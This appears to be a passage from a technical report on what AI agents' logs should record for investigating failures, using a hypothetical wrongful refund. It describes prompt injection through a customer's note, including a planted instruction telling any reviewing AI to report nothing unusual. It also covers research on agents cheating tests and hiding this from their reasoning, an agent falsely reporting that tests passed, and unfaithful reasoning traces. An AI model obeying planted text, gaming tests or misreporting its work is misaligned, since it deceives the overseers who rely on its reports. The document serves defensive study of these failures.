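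Clearing old tool results causes a different problem. If a developer turns this feature on, Anthropic's servers remove the oldest results before the model reads the request. By default, they do this once the context passes 100,000 tokens and keep the latest three tool calls with their results. The customer's own copy of the conversation stays whole, so a log of what the shop sent would show the note in every request, even when the model saw only a placeholder saying that the result had been removed. The reply includes the number of results cleared. Because the servers clear the oldest first, a shop that logs this number can usually work out which ones were gone.

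Anthropic describes the cleared results as "re-fetchable". That is fair for a file that nobody edits, but a web page may have changed since the agent read it, and a database row may now show the refund.

The agent can also save material to its memory files before the servers clear it. Each memory entry should include the identifier of the result it came from. Otherwise, a sentence from a stranger's email could be mistaken for the agent's own note in a later session.

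### Labels for source and trust

A log can attach a label to each passage as it enters the context. For the customer's note, the label might be:

- Source: support inbox, message 5521
- Author: customer, through the public contact form
- Trust: outside, unverified
- Received by: support agent, from its second model call onwards
- Changes: none, full text
- Copy: pointer and fingerprint

The label has to show who wrote the text as well as where it was stored. The EchoLeak email was in an employee's mailbox on the company's own system, but a stranger had written it. Similarly, a shop controls its order database, but one field may hold delivery instructions that the customer typed. A single label for the whole row would assign the customer's text the same level of trust as the price.

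Reddy and Gujral propose labeling outside text as a defense. The scaffold would wrap the text in tags, and the system prompt would tell the model never to treat anything inside them as a command. A model may still obey the text, but even then an investigator can use the tags.

Existing formats record only part of this. OpenTelemetry's message format marks each message as coming from the system, the user, the model or a tool, so the customer's note and the order's price would both count as tool results. Its fields for document searches identify the data source but not who wrote a document or how far to trust it, so a company has to add fields for those itself.

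Labels are harder to maintain once a model has mixed several passages together. The cautious rule is to give anything the model writes the lowest trust level among the passages it had read:

*T*(output) = min(*T*(input₁), *T*(input₂), …, *T*(inputₙ))

The shop could then require a person's approval for any payment based on low-trust text. But the support agent reads a customer's note for almost every complaint, so everything it wrote afterwards, including the handoff to the payment agent, would also count as low-trust. Staff would have to review nearly every refund and would soon approve them with little scrutiny.

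It is better to give the note to a separate model call that has no tools and can return only a few fixed fields, such as an order number and a complaint type from a set list, so the agent that sends email never sees the customer's wording. Gruss made a similar point about EchoLeak, arguing that the basic flaw in agents is that they process trusted and untrusted data together. An attacker could still choose a false complaint type, but couldn't supply an email address if none of the fields could hold one.

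### Linking a passage to an action

Labels show what content the model received, but an investigator also has to work out which passage led to the action. Researchers use the term "provenance" for a record of where something came from.

The simplest method is to look for the same text in both places. If the outside address appears in the customer's note and nowhere else in the context, the agent almost certainly took it from there, because a model is unlikely to invent a stranger's working address. The figure 640 is weaker evidence, since it could also appear in a product code or an old invoice. Text matching also can't detect an instruction that the agent carried out in its own words.

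AgentSight and Agent-Warden automatically trace links between programs and files, but neither can determine which of a hundred paragraphs in a model's input led it to make a particular request.

A more direct test is to remove a passage, run the agent again and see whether it still takes the action. Anthropic's researchers similarly altered the evidence in old transcripts to learn why their models had attacked real systems. For order 7713, the shop could run the support agent 50 times with the note as written and 50 times without the suspicious sentence, using simulated tools so that no email is sent. If the agent tried to email the invoice in 45 of the first 50 runs and in none of the others, the sentence would be the likely cause.

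If nobody knows which passage to suspect, testing 40 passages one at a time, with 50 runs each, takes 2,000 runs. If only one passage is responsible, the shop can remove half of them, see whether the behavior stops, and keep halving the group that contains the cause. This takes six rounds and about 300 runs. Halving fails if two passages can each produce the action alone, because removing one changes nothing.

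All of these methods need the exact text that entered the context. Wang and colleagues found a growing number of studies on provenance and on diagnosing failures in their survey, but they also warn that detailed logs may not provide enough evidence.

### Other people's text in the shop's log

Much of what an agent reads is about people who have no relationship with the company that runs it. A customer who writes to a shop expects the shop to have the letter, but the letter may mention a neighbor's illness or a relative's address. An agent that searches the web or reads a shared inbox collects this kind of information about many more people, and few of them would know who to ask to delete it.

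Copyright is another objection to logging full copies of web pages. An agent that researches products all day might read thousands of pages, and the log would accumulate a large collection of other people's work. Claude Code limits quotations, probably for copyright reasons, and that limit would achieve little if the log kept every page in full. Logging a fingerprint and a link to a public archive avoids holding the copy, but the shop then depends on what the archive saved.

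Confidential documents copied into the log can lose the protection they had at their source. Microsoft avoids this by keeping references and sensitivity labels in Copilot's audit log and directing companies that need the prompts and replies to separate legal-search tools. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* says this approach also limits the damage from a stolen administrator account.

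The shop can copy the sensitivity label along with the text and apply the source's access rules to the copy. It can also be selective about what it copies, since copies are most useful for text that an outsider wrote and that may not exist anywhere else later, such as a web page or an incoming email.

### Hostile text inside the log

A planted instruction is still an instruction after the scaffold stores it in a log, and AI systems increasingly read logs. Microsoft's documentation describes analysts asking Security Copilot to investigate an alert and summarize what happened. A tool listed in Anthropic's *Tools reference* runs a command in the background and feeds each line of its output to Claude, so Claude can react to new log entries. AgentSight depends on a second model to judge the activity it records.

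An attacker could therefore put two instructions in a note, one telling the shop's agent to email the invoice and another telling any AI that reviews the record to report that nothing unusual happened. If the reviewing AI could also search files or send messages, the second instruction could do more damage than the first, because systems that investigate incidents often have access to many other systems.

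Stripping suspicious text out of the log would destroy the evidence, and a filter that missed the instruction the first time might well miss it again. It is safer for the shop to keep outside text in its own labeled field, give the reviewing model no tools that send or change anything, and have a person read the original passage before closing a serious case. Simple programs can run some checks without any risk of obeying the text, such as whether an email recipient's address belongs to the customer. Separate fields also stop an older attack, in which a message contains line breaks and a false timestamp so that part of it looks like a genuine log entry.

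## Whether to keep the model's intermediate reasoning

A log of everything the support agent read can prove that the customer's note reached it, but an investigator would still have to work out how the agent interpreted the note. The agent's reasoning trace may include that interpretation, and a line such as "the note asks for $640, so refund $640" could save the shop hundreds of test runs. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), asks developers to log such traces. Other writers consider the traces misleading or dangerous to hold.

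### Four kinds of text that people call reasoning

People use the word "reasoning" for text that differs in who writes it and when. These invented examples for the $640 refund show how far apart the versions can be:

| Kind of text | Who writes it, and when | What it might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | The payment agent's model, before it calls the refund tool | "Handoff asks for 640. Order price is 64? The charge was 900, so 640 will clear. Go ahead." |
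| Provider's summary | A second model, from the raw trace | "Checking the refund against the original charge" |
| Plan written as output | The payment agent's model, for whoever is watching | "I'll refund the order and then confirm it." |
| Explanation afterwards | The agent, when Maya asks what happened | "I refunded $640 because the customer paid twice." |

Only the raw trace shows that the agent noticed the price and went ahead anyway. The summary is accurate but omits the one detail that matters, the plan contains no amount, and the explanation is false. Agents' closing messages sometimes contain false claims, as in the coding session where an agent reported that tests had passed when it had never run them.

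If the log puts different kinds of text into one field called "reasoning", a reader will probably give them equal weight. Each entry should therefore record what kind of text it is, which model wrote it and when.

### What providers give their customers

Most companies that rent a model can't log the raw trace, because the provider doesn't send it in readable form. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* explains that customers instead get a summary written by a different model, and that on newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, they get the summary only if they ask for it. Otherwise the reply has an empty text field and a "signature", an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The customer sends the signature back with the next request so that the model can continue from that reasoning.

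An agent's log may lack reasoning that users expect to find there. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening Claude Code's session logs to read the agent's reasoning and finding a 600-character signature but no text. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, and Anthropic switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models.

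OpenAI doesn't expose raw reasoning either. A developer can ask for a summary, though OpenAI may first require the organization to verify itself. If the developer has told OpenAI not to store the conversation, the reply also includes an encrypted copy of the reasoning. Google offers summaries on request and encrypted "thought signatures" for its Gemini 3 and 2.5 models. Grok 4.7 returns encrypted reasoning with every response, according to xAI's *Model Capabilities*.

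Some providers are more open about their models' reasoning. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes a field that contains the chain of thought as plain text, which the customer must send back in later requests if the agent used tools. The scaffold then has to keep the text anyway, so logging it takes little more work. Two of Mistral's models include their full thinking at the high setting. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep everything the model writes.

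| Provider | Readable by default | Readable on request | Encrypted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (newer models) | Nothing | Summary | Yes |
| OpenAI | Nothing | Summary | Yes, if OpenAI doesn't store the conversation |
| Google (Gemini 3 and 2.5) | Nothing | Summary | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Full text | Full text | Not needed |

Even without the text, the log can hold useful facts about the reasoning:

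- **How much there was.** OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens, which can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands. If the payment agent wrote almost none before sending $640, it probably didn't weigh the amount in its trace.
- **Whether the text is hidden or never existed.** Claude can skip reasoning on a simple request, in which case the reply has no reasoning block. An empty block means that the model did reason and the service withheld the text. A log that stored only the text would show a blank in both cases.
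- **Whether the model still had its earlier reasoning.** OpenAI drops saved reasoning if the developer moves to another model family and, from GPT-6.2 on, if the developer edits earlier messages. The reply can include the reason. An agent that contradicts its own plan at the fortieth call may have lost the reasoning behind it.

Some models also write short progress updates between tool calls for the person watching. These belong with plans in the log, but if a developer asks Anthropic for reasoning summaries, the updates and summaries arrive in the same format and can't be told apart. A separate setting returns only the updates. Asking Claude to write out its internal reasoning in the reply isn't a reliable alternative, because several of Anthropic's models may refuse.

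### What a trace can reveal

Some reasoning traces state directly why the agent acted. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what agents write after a prompt injection: "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A sentence like that in the support agent's trace would nearly settle whether the customer's note caused the refund.

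In the best-known experiment, which Ezell and colleagues cite, Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained a reasoning model by rewarding it when its code passed a set of tests. The model sometimes found a way to skip the tests, and it wrote about this plan in its trace beforehand. The researchers had a weaker model, GPT-4o, look for the cheating. GPT-4o caught 60% of it from the actions and outputs alone and 95% when it could read the reasoning.

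These figures support reading traces but not necessarily storing them, because a monitor can read a trace as it appears and the company can then delete it. Stored traces help when nobody noticed the problem at the time, as in Anthropic's search of its old test runs.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why traces reveal anything. The first is necessity, which arises because most current models handle each token in a fixed number of processing steps and can't fit a long chain of reasoning into one pass. They have to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person does long division on paper. For hard enough tasks, some of the reasoning must appear in the trace, and by default people can understand it. The second reason is propensity, a model's tendency to write out its thinking even when it doesn't need to.

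Traces are more reliable when the model has to write out its reasoning to complete the task, but not every task requires this. The payment agent can copy $640 from a note into a refund request without writing out any steps, so its trace might not mention the note. Breaking into another company's systems takes dozens of dependent steps, some of which would have to appear in the trace. Stored traces are therefore likely to be more informative about complicated failures than about simple slips, though even for a slip, the trace may show where the wrong figure first appeared.

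### Measuring how much a trace reveals

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of an agent's behavior, such as whether it cheated. The company built 13 evaluations covering 24 environments, of three types:

- **Intervention:** the researchers change something in the agent's surroundings, such as adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the trace why the behavior changed.
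- **Process:** experts list the few valid ways to solve a problem, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used.
- **Outcome property:** the researchers can measure something about the result, such as cheating, and the monitor has to predict it.

In its basic form, the score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor flags by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of the cheating runs and clears 90% of the honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags every run scores 1 × 0 = 0, because it clears none of the honest ones.

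In almost every setting, monitoring worked substantially better with access to the model's reasoning than with only its actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. At the same level of ability, a smaller model that reasons at length can be easier to monitor than a larger one that reasons briefly, though it takes more computing. A company that cares about traces could choose its agents' models and settings partly for how easy they are to monitor.

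The results were uneven. Monitors did very poorly on one test of whether models reveal that they are telling users what they want to hear. A customer service agent may well have that fault, and could approve a refund to placate an angry customer. OpenAI also warns that its tests may not be realistic and that each covers only one aspect of reasoning. Its finding that reinforcement learning (training by reward) didn't make models noticeably harder to monitor is based on two training runs.

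Measurements of monitorability can mislead. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an error in one of OpenAI's earlier results, in which monitorability seemed to fall late in a training run. The team had run each question 30 times with a change to the agent's surroundings and 30 times without, and kept the questions where the change seemed to affect the behavior. When a change has no real effect, chance produces an apparent increase about half the time, so the score included many questions with nothing to detect. The team now uses 60% of the runs to choose the questions and the rest to compute the score. With the new method, the later results were too unreliable to report, and the apparent fall disappeared.

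OpenAI has committed to publishing these scores for its future frontier reasoning models as long as reading traces remains an important part of its safety strategy. A company choosing a model could check them before paying to store traces. For companies that receive full traces, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a cheaper test, in which an ordinary language model rates the traces for legibility and coverage.

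### What models leave out

Researchers call a reasoning trace faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. To test faithfulness, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave two reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of traces and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

In another experiment, a model learned to pick wrong answers that training mistakenly rewarded. It picked them on more than 99% of questions, but in most versions of the test it gave the reason in fewer than 2% of its reasoning traces.

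Related studies also found that a model's written reasoning can differ from how it reached its answer. According to *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how models reason, models given the correct answer as a hint often make up a derivation that leads to it, and models sometimes correct a mistake internally without changing the written steps. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which models used a hint but denied seeing one. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model can keep writing long after it has settled on its answer, so some of the written reasoning may not have affected the answer.

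Other results are more favorable. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though the study used only hints that appealed to the user's opinion. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites findings that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the reasoning to do the task. This fits Korbak and colleagues' argument, since a model can use a hint on a multiple-choice question without writing anything about it.

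There is no general measure of how faithful an agent's traces are. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that existing tests depend on particular tasks and may not carry over to other tasks or models. Guan and colleagues argue that a trace can be useful without being fully faithful. For example, a reader can still follow a model's long multiplication if the model never writes down that 2 × 2 = 4.

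The chance that an agent will admit an influence matters a great deal for an investigator. Suppose that the other evidence makes it 50% likely that the customer's note caused the $640 refund. Suppose also that an agent that ignored the note would still, 5% of the time, write that it was following it. Then:

| How often an agent influenced by the note admits it | Chance the note was the cause, if the trace admits it | Chance the note was the cause, if the trace doesn't mention it |
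|---|---|---|
| 25% | 83% | 44% |
| 39% | 89% | 39% |
| 90% | 95% | 10% |

At the rates that Chen and colleagues measured, an admission would be strong evidence, but silence would hardly change the odds, so the shop's records should treat the two differently. If an agent admits influence only 25% of the time, finding no sign of manipulation in its reasoning would lower the probability that it was manipulated only from 50% to 44%.

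### "Record the call, not the commentary"

The quoted rule comes from hoop.dev's *Audit trail for tool-using agent*. The company, which sells a gateway that records agents' tool calls, considers the chain of thought a story told by the agent. It warns that teams log the reasoning because their framework supplies it, then discover during an incident that they never logged the dangerous call with its real arguments.

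r00t4dog (2026), in *Day 26｜Agent 做錯事後，Audit Log 應該記 Prompt 還是 Action？*, a practitioner's article from Taiwan, reaches a similar conclusion without a product to sell. It lists seven kinds of event that an audit should connect: the request, the delegation, the planning, the policy decision, the approval, the execution and the outcome. The planning entry holds the proposed action as structured data, along with the agent's instance and version, and the audit doesn't require any chain of thought.

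The argument is stronger against replacing calls with reasoning than against keeping both. For order 7713, the recorded request for 64000 cents proves what the agent asked for better than any reasoning text could. But suppose the log held the exact handoff, which specified a $64 refund, and the payment agent's request for $640. The shop would know that the payment agent introduced the error, but not whether it misread the amount or decided to refund more. A reasoning trace might help explain which happened, and the shop could test that explanation by rerunning the agent.

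Exact calls and outcomes are worth more than reasoning, so they come first for any company with limited time. The remaining question is whether the extra evidence from keeping the reasoning justifies the extra risk.

### Private data, lawsuits and copied models

A reasoning trace repeats private details from whatever the agent read, and it can add new ones. A shop's agent might infer from a customer's late-night messages and pharmacy orders that the customer is depressed, and write that down while choosing a tone for its reply. Nobody told the shop this, and it may be wrong. Software that removes names and card numbers would probably leave the inference in place. The customer is also unlikely to know the inference exists, and so can't ask the shop to correct it.

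Traces also create legal exposure. A lawyer for an unhappy customer could quote "the customer probably won't notice" from the shop's files, even if the agent rejected the idea in the next line and paid in full. People have bad ideas too, but they rarely write them all down. This gives companies a reason not to store traces, or to delete them quickly. But an embarrassing sentence may also be the customer's best evidence of what went wrong, and many legal systems require companies to preserve evidence once a dispute is in sight.

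Providers have their own reason to hide traces, because a competitor can use them to train a new model to imitate an existing one. This practice is called distillation, and the worked steps are more useful for it than the answers alone. OpenAI describes its removal of saved reasoning, such as when a developer switches model families, as one of its safeguards against distillation. Anthropic says that summaries prevent misuse. By contrast, DeepSeek's documentation for an earlier model told users they could "view, display, and distill" the reasoning. Distillation is a minor concern for a business that rents an agent, but a rival would like to steal the raw traces that an AI developer stores from its own models.

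Readers can also mistake a trace for proof of motive. Traces are often written in the first person, so a manager who sees "I'll send the larger amount" may conclude that the agent meant to overpay, when the sentence might be one of several options the model tried out. A provider's summary adds another risk, because a second model wrote it and neither the manager nor the shop can check what it left out. Anyone who writes up an incident should quote the trace as text the model produced, and look for a tool call or test run that supports any conclusion drawn from it.

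### Whether storing traces teaches models to hide intent

Baker and colleagues also penalized a model for writing about cheating and found that such training can teach a model to keep cheating without showing it in its trace. This is one of several reasons why Korbak and colleagues call monitorability fragile. They want developers to measure it, publish the results and consider it before changing how they train models. According to Guan and colleagues, OpenAI aims to avoid strong direct training pressure on the chain of thought.

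Storing a trace doesn't change the model that wrote it. The risk is that training could come to depend on the stored text, and Korbak and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A developer could train on the traces directly, to make them shorter or more polite. People rating a model's answers might see the reasoning and mark down an answer because of it. A developer who uses traces to find and fix flaws in its training tasks could, over many rounds, end up favoring models whose traces look clean.

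Showing traces to the public could add to the pressure on companies to train the reasoning to look safe. Korbak and colleagues considered recommending public access, since users could spot and report problems, but made no recommendation either way. They worried that companies would start training the reasoning this way to avoid legal and reputational trouble.

A company that rents its model and keeps traces in a locked store adds very little to this risk, because it doesn't train the model. The risk is greater for AI developers, which hold the traces and run the training. They could bar their training systems from the trace store and log every use of it. But Korbak and colleagues think that some training on reasoning might make models safer, and a developer that bans it entirely could miss those gains. It might instead require a deliberate, recorded decision each time it trains on traces.

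Traces may become less informative even if nobody trains on them. Korbak and colleagues describe experimental designs in which a model reasons in its internal numbers and may not need to write its thoughts down at all. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity, could then provide another record. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues saw promising progress in this research but wrote that reliable, practical tools for overseeing agents would require further breakthroughs. Only somebody with access to the model's internals could produce such a record, so a shop that rents a model would depend on the provider to create and keep it.

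### Keeping traces briefly, sealed or only for risky actions

**Short retention** reduces how much private text a thief or a lawyer could obtain, but the right period is hard to choose. A customer who receives $576 too much has little reason to complain, so the shop might not notice until it checks its accounts at the end of the month. A 30-day limit could delete the trace just as the shop started to investigate. Ninety days would leave more time, and the shop could extend the period automatically when a refund exceeds the price of its order, a customer disputes a charge or a policy check blocks a call. Similarly, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic in 2025 kept data for up to two years instead of its usual 30 days when it detected violations of its usage policies. Automatic extensions don't help when nobody detects the failure, as with the January break-in by one of Anthropic's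 models.

**Sealed storage** keeps traces longer but makes them harder to read. The company encrypts each trace and splits the key between two people, perhaps the head of security and an outside lawyer. The ordinary log holds only a fingerprint of the trace. Engineers then can't browse customers' private details or draw hasty conclusions about the agent's motives, and destroying the key makes every copy unreadable at once. However, a court can still order the company to open the store, and engineers can't use the traces for routine debugging.

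The encrypted reasoning blocks that providers send are already a kind of sealed record, but the provider controls the key. A company that saves them with the complete conversation may be able to resume the session later and question the agent. OpenAI tested follow-up questions, such as whether a model had used a hint, with the model's original reasoning still in its context. The questions made the models easier to monitor, but most of the gain came from reading the new reasoning the models produced while answering, and the answers alone helped less. A company that received only the answers, or a summary of the new reasoning, would therefore learn less than OpenAI did.

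The shop would also have to act before the provider retired the model, and leave the saved conversation unchanged. On several of Anthropic's newest models, the service may reject a request if an earlier message has been changed. Storing the blocks costs little, but the shop shouldn't rely on them.

**Keeping traces only for high-risk actions** limits collection to those somebody is likely to need. In Anthropic's replies, the reasoning comes before the tool call it leads to, so the scaffold could hold the reasoning in memory and save it only if the call is a payment, a deletion or an email to an outside address.

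For order 7713, that rule would save the payment agent's reasoning about the refund but lose the support agent's reasoning about the note, because reading a note isn't a risky action. The scaffold should therefore wait until both agents finish the job, then keep every trace from it if any call was risky. Blocked calls should count too, since an investigator would want to understand why an agent tried something forbidden.

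Keeping reasoning traces only for runs that include a risky action saves a modest amount of storage. At 2,000 reasoning tokens per call, a company with a thousand runs a day and 100 calls per run would accumulate about 0.3 TB of traces a year, roughly as much as the rest of its logged text with repeats removed. If one run in twenty includes a risky action, this falls to about 15 GB. The larger benefit is that the company no longer stores the model's speculation about the other 95% of its customers' cases. However, it will have no traces for harm that comes from an action it considered safe, such as when a coding agent misreads a file and gives bad advice.

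The three measures work better together than alone, since selection limits whose data the company holds, sealing limits who can read it, and a time limit restricts how long it stays. How much effort they deserve depends on how much of the reasoning the company receives. A company that gets full traces from DeepSeek or runs its own model has a lot to protect and probably needs all three. A shop that gets a sentence or two of summary per step could reasonably store it with its customers' letters, under the same access rules and deletion dates.

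## What existing agent logs contain and how well they explain failures

Most agent logs record each model call and tool call well, but they contain much less about reasoning and permissions and often don't let a reader trace work that passes between agents. Experiments suggest that even with a complete trace, readers often fail to find the step where a run went wrong.

### What research systems record

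Wang and colleagues compared logging systems in a survey of 90 studies. They searched digital libraries for phrases such as "agent log" and "agent provenance", focusing on major conferences and journals, and collected 117 candidate papers published from 2023 to August 2026. They kept papers that studied the records AI agents produce while running, made a substantial contribution to logging or log analysis, and gave enough detail for a comparison. They then checked the main conferences and journals again and added recent papers by hand.

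Some of the 90 studies are about producing logs, and the rest organize or analyze them. Wang and colleagues rated the systems that produce logs against ten yes-or-no criteria:

| Criterion | What the log covers, or how it gets there | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | The steps of one run, linked together | Common |
| Invocation | Single calls to models and tools | Common |
| Communication | Messages and handoffs between agents or systems | Patchy |
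| Execution context | Which agents took part, and their states | Common |
| Input and result | Prompts, replies, arguments, returned data | Common |
| Runtime metadata | Times, tokens, cost | Common |
| Reasoning | Plans or reasons the agent wrote down | Much rarer |
| Permission information | What the agent was allowed to do | Much rarer |
| Integrated instrumentation | Capture inside the agent's own software | Most systems |
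| Boundary interception | Capture at a gateway, protocol or operating system | Few systems |

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to where the information comes from. Software can observe a call and its result directly, but it can log reasoning and permissions only if somebody exposes them or attaches them to the action. Shi and DiFranzo found a similar imbalance in the 63 public documents they studied.

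Handoffs are patchy because a log can record both ends without recording what connects them.

Some tools try to fill in missing reasoning afterwards. One of them, Watson, uses a second model to reconstruct what an agent might have been thinking from its inputs and outputs. For the $640 refund, this would produce the second model's guess at why the agent acted as it did.

The ratings are coarse, because a yes means only that a system records some information of that kind. The survey also leaves out industrial documentation and papers that introduce a tool without enough technical detail, so it describes research prototypes better than the products companies use.

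### What Claude Code, Codex and Cowork record

Claude Code's telemetry is off by default, and Anthropic's *Monitoring* page explains how to enable it. Niemi lists the events that Claude Code then sends:

- each request to the model, with the model's name, cost, token counts and delay
- each tool result, with the tool's name, its duration and whether it succeeded
- each decision to allow a tool call, showing whether a person or an automatic rule approved it
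- each user prompt and each error

Every event also includes the user's email address, the organization and the session, but the text of prompts and tool arguments is hidden by default. The approval event records more than most research prototypes do, but it wouldn't show whether Tom had seen the amount.

Claude Code can also link agents in a single trace. When one agent starts another, the second agent's spans appear under the call that started it. Anthropic still describes tracing as a beta feature whose field names may change.

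Codex has separate settings for where its logs, traces and metrics go because the three usually serve different purposes, according to Lin's *feat(otel): safe tracing*, a note attached to a change in Codex's code. OpenAI uses the logs internally for security monitoring and deliberately includes tool arguments, outputs and sometimes users' text. Other companies get less by default. Comet, whose Opik software displays Codex traces, reports that the traces show structure, timing and token counts but omit the developer's prompts unless someone changes a setting. Once a company configures the export, Codex also sends figures on tool calls and approvals, according to AWS's *Set up OpenTelemetry for OpenAI Codex*.

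Codex also keeps files on the developer's computer. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* says these include logs and, if history saving is on, a history file. An investigator might therefore find text on an employee's laptop that is missing from the company's log, unless the employee has deleted it.

For Cowork, Anthropic's *Monitoring* page limits the export to customers on Team and Enterprise plans, and an administrator has to configure it.

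Companies that want more than the defaults can add a separate tool. Agent Security Index's *Agent audit & observability*, a directory last updated in November 2026, lists 13 of them. One, Beacon, records prompts, responses, commands, file edits and approvals from Claude Code, Codex and more than 20 other scaffolds. Another, Agentmetry, links its log entries with fingerprints.

### Finding the failing step in a complete trace

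Researchers test how well traces explain failures by collecting failed runs, having people mark the step that caused each failure, and asking AI models to find that step.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, an early dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts marked the decisive error in each run, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Labeling took them about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per run, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels. The best AI accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the exact step.

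Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, asked models to find every error in a trace, not just the decisive one. Their 148 traces used a format based on OpenTelemetry and contained 841 errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% on identifying both the type and location of errors. Some traces were too long for the models to read in full.

Models have improved a lot since 2025, but longer runs have kept it hard to find the cause of a failure. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs from tasks such as programming, travel planning and using websites. The runs averaged 156 steps, and the cause came a median of 48 steps before the end. In one run, an agent recorded a nightly hotel price as the price for two nights. Later planning and checks corrected a different mistake in the budget but not this one.

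The best existing method found the exact step in 13.2% of these runs. A new method found it in 24.1% and came within five steps in 37.4%. The new method summarizes the run in segments, retrieves the original text of suspicious steps and compares it with any instructions an earlier agent handed over. Those figures come from a small model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On a subset of 200 runs, the new method reached 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3.

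People find this hard too. At least two people labeled each of 294 long runs, and pairs of labelers chose the same step only 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of pairs, their choices were more than 20 steps apart. The models' scores look less poor next to these results, which are the closest thing to a human baseline. The comparison is loose because the models had to match a final label that experts had reviewed, while the labelers only had to match each other. The labelers were also computer science students who hadn't built the agents, so a developer who knew the payment agent well might do better.

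### High scores from shortcuts

Some methods score well at locating failures without analyzing what happened. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a set of runs in which always naming the last step as the point of failure was right 96% of the time, better than every trained method tested. Many of those failures were omissions, which were labeled at the step where the agent gave up, usually the last one.

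Programs can also find planted errors from the wording of individual steps. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined a benchmark whose makers had caused failures by inserting an instruction at one step. A simple program that scored the words of each step separately found the faulty step in all 311 runs of one text-game agent, though it can't have checked whether a step contradicted something earlier. GPT-4.1 found 58.8% of the faulty steps. Models that Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark's answers scored nearly 100%, then lost 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the planted error.

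A second benchmark mixed planted errors with ones that agents had made on their own. The word-scoring approach found 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, compared with 54.5% of the natural ones for GPT-4.1. A company choosing a diagnostic tool should therefore ask how it performs on natural failures, because a tool that recognizes signs that an error was planted would be little help when a real refund goes wrong.

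### What happens when researchers remove fields

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, tested whether a log needs the text an agent read as well as the text it wrote. They collected 220 natural failures from three agent systems and gave a diagnosing model different parts of each record:

| What the model could read | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
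| Everything except the description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| Everything except the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither the description nor the inputs | 54% | 17% |

The description covers the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design and code. Chen and colleagues call it metadata, though much of it would usually be called content. Their headline result is a 76% improvement from full traces, a rise of 13 percentage points from 17% to 30%.

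This is some of the best evidence for keeping complete inputs, because the failures occurred naturally and the model became less accurate whenever part of the input was missing. Even with complete traces, the model missed about 70% of the causes. Re-running the system from suspicious steps raised accuracy only to 33.3%. In one of the three systems, early errors were especially hard to diagnose. Accuracy there was 8% for errors in the first third of a run and 52% for errors in the last third.

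*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) removed fields more systematically, using synthetic runs in which a chain of components had to update one record, such as an order. In 216 of the 312 runs, one of nine components chose a reference to the wrong record. The error had no visible effect until a later component looked up the reference and updated the wrong record, and a final check then reported a mismatch. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, had to say whether each run had failed and which step had introduced the error.

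One version of the trace kept only event names, statuses, links between steps, and the names and arguments of tools. The models still recognized almost every failure but found its origin at most 0.5% of the time. In 97.9% of cases they blamed the update, which in the refund example would mean blaming the refund call for the $640 without asking where the figure came from. The failures were easy to recognize because the final check had reported them. Order 7713 had no such check, and its refund call returned a success.

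Zhu and Pu then removed one group of fields at a time. The figures below are the lowest and highest scores among the five models for finding the exact step:

| What the trace held | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 40.3% | 100% |
| Without the decision (which reference a component chose) | 0% | 0% |
| Without provenance (what each reference pointed to, and retrieved documents) | 9.0% | 66.0% |
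| Without links between steps | 56.2% | 100% |
| Without tool inputs, results and changes of state | 81.2% | 100% |
| Without the final check's expected and actual values | 39.6% | 99.3% |
| Without statuses and error messages | 41.0% | 100% |
| Only identity, decision, provenance and the final check's values | 86.1% | 100% |
| The same, without identity | 5.6% | 61.8% |

The row of zeros is less informative than it looks, because each faulty run had a twin that differed only in the decision field. Removing that field made the two runs identical, so the models had no way to tell them apart. The large losses from removing provenance and identity are better evidence. The decision in this test was also only the reference a component chose, which a log could record in one short field without any chain of thought.

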